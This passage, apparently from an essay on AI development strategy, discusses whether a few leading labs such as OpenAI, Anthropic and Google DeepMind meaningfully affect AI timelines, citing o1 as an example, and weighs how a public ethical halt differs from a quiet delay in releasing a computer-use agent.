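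Others think a few developers matter a great deal. They point to o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had been trying similar methods, but competitors invested heavily only after OpenAI had shown a working product. If that account is right, an idea's release date may not be fixed even when many researchers are already pursuing it. One commenter guessed that human-level AI might arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. That guess concerns three companies giving up their main business, but it illustrates how a group can have a large effect even when each member's effect seems small.

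A company that stops for ethical reasons may also influence people who would ignore a quiet delay. If Anthropic gave up a profitable business because it feared a catastrophe, employees at other laboratories and their families would probably notice. Holding back a computer-use agent for a few months would have been much less dramatic, and few people would have known about it unless Anthropic had announced that it had a working agent and explained why it was waiting. That announcement might have encouraged rivals to hurry.
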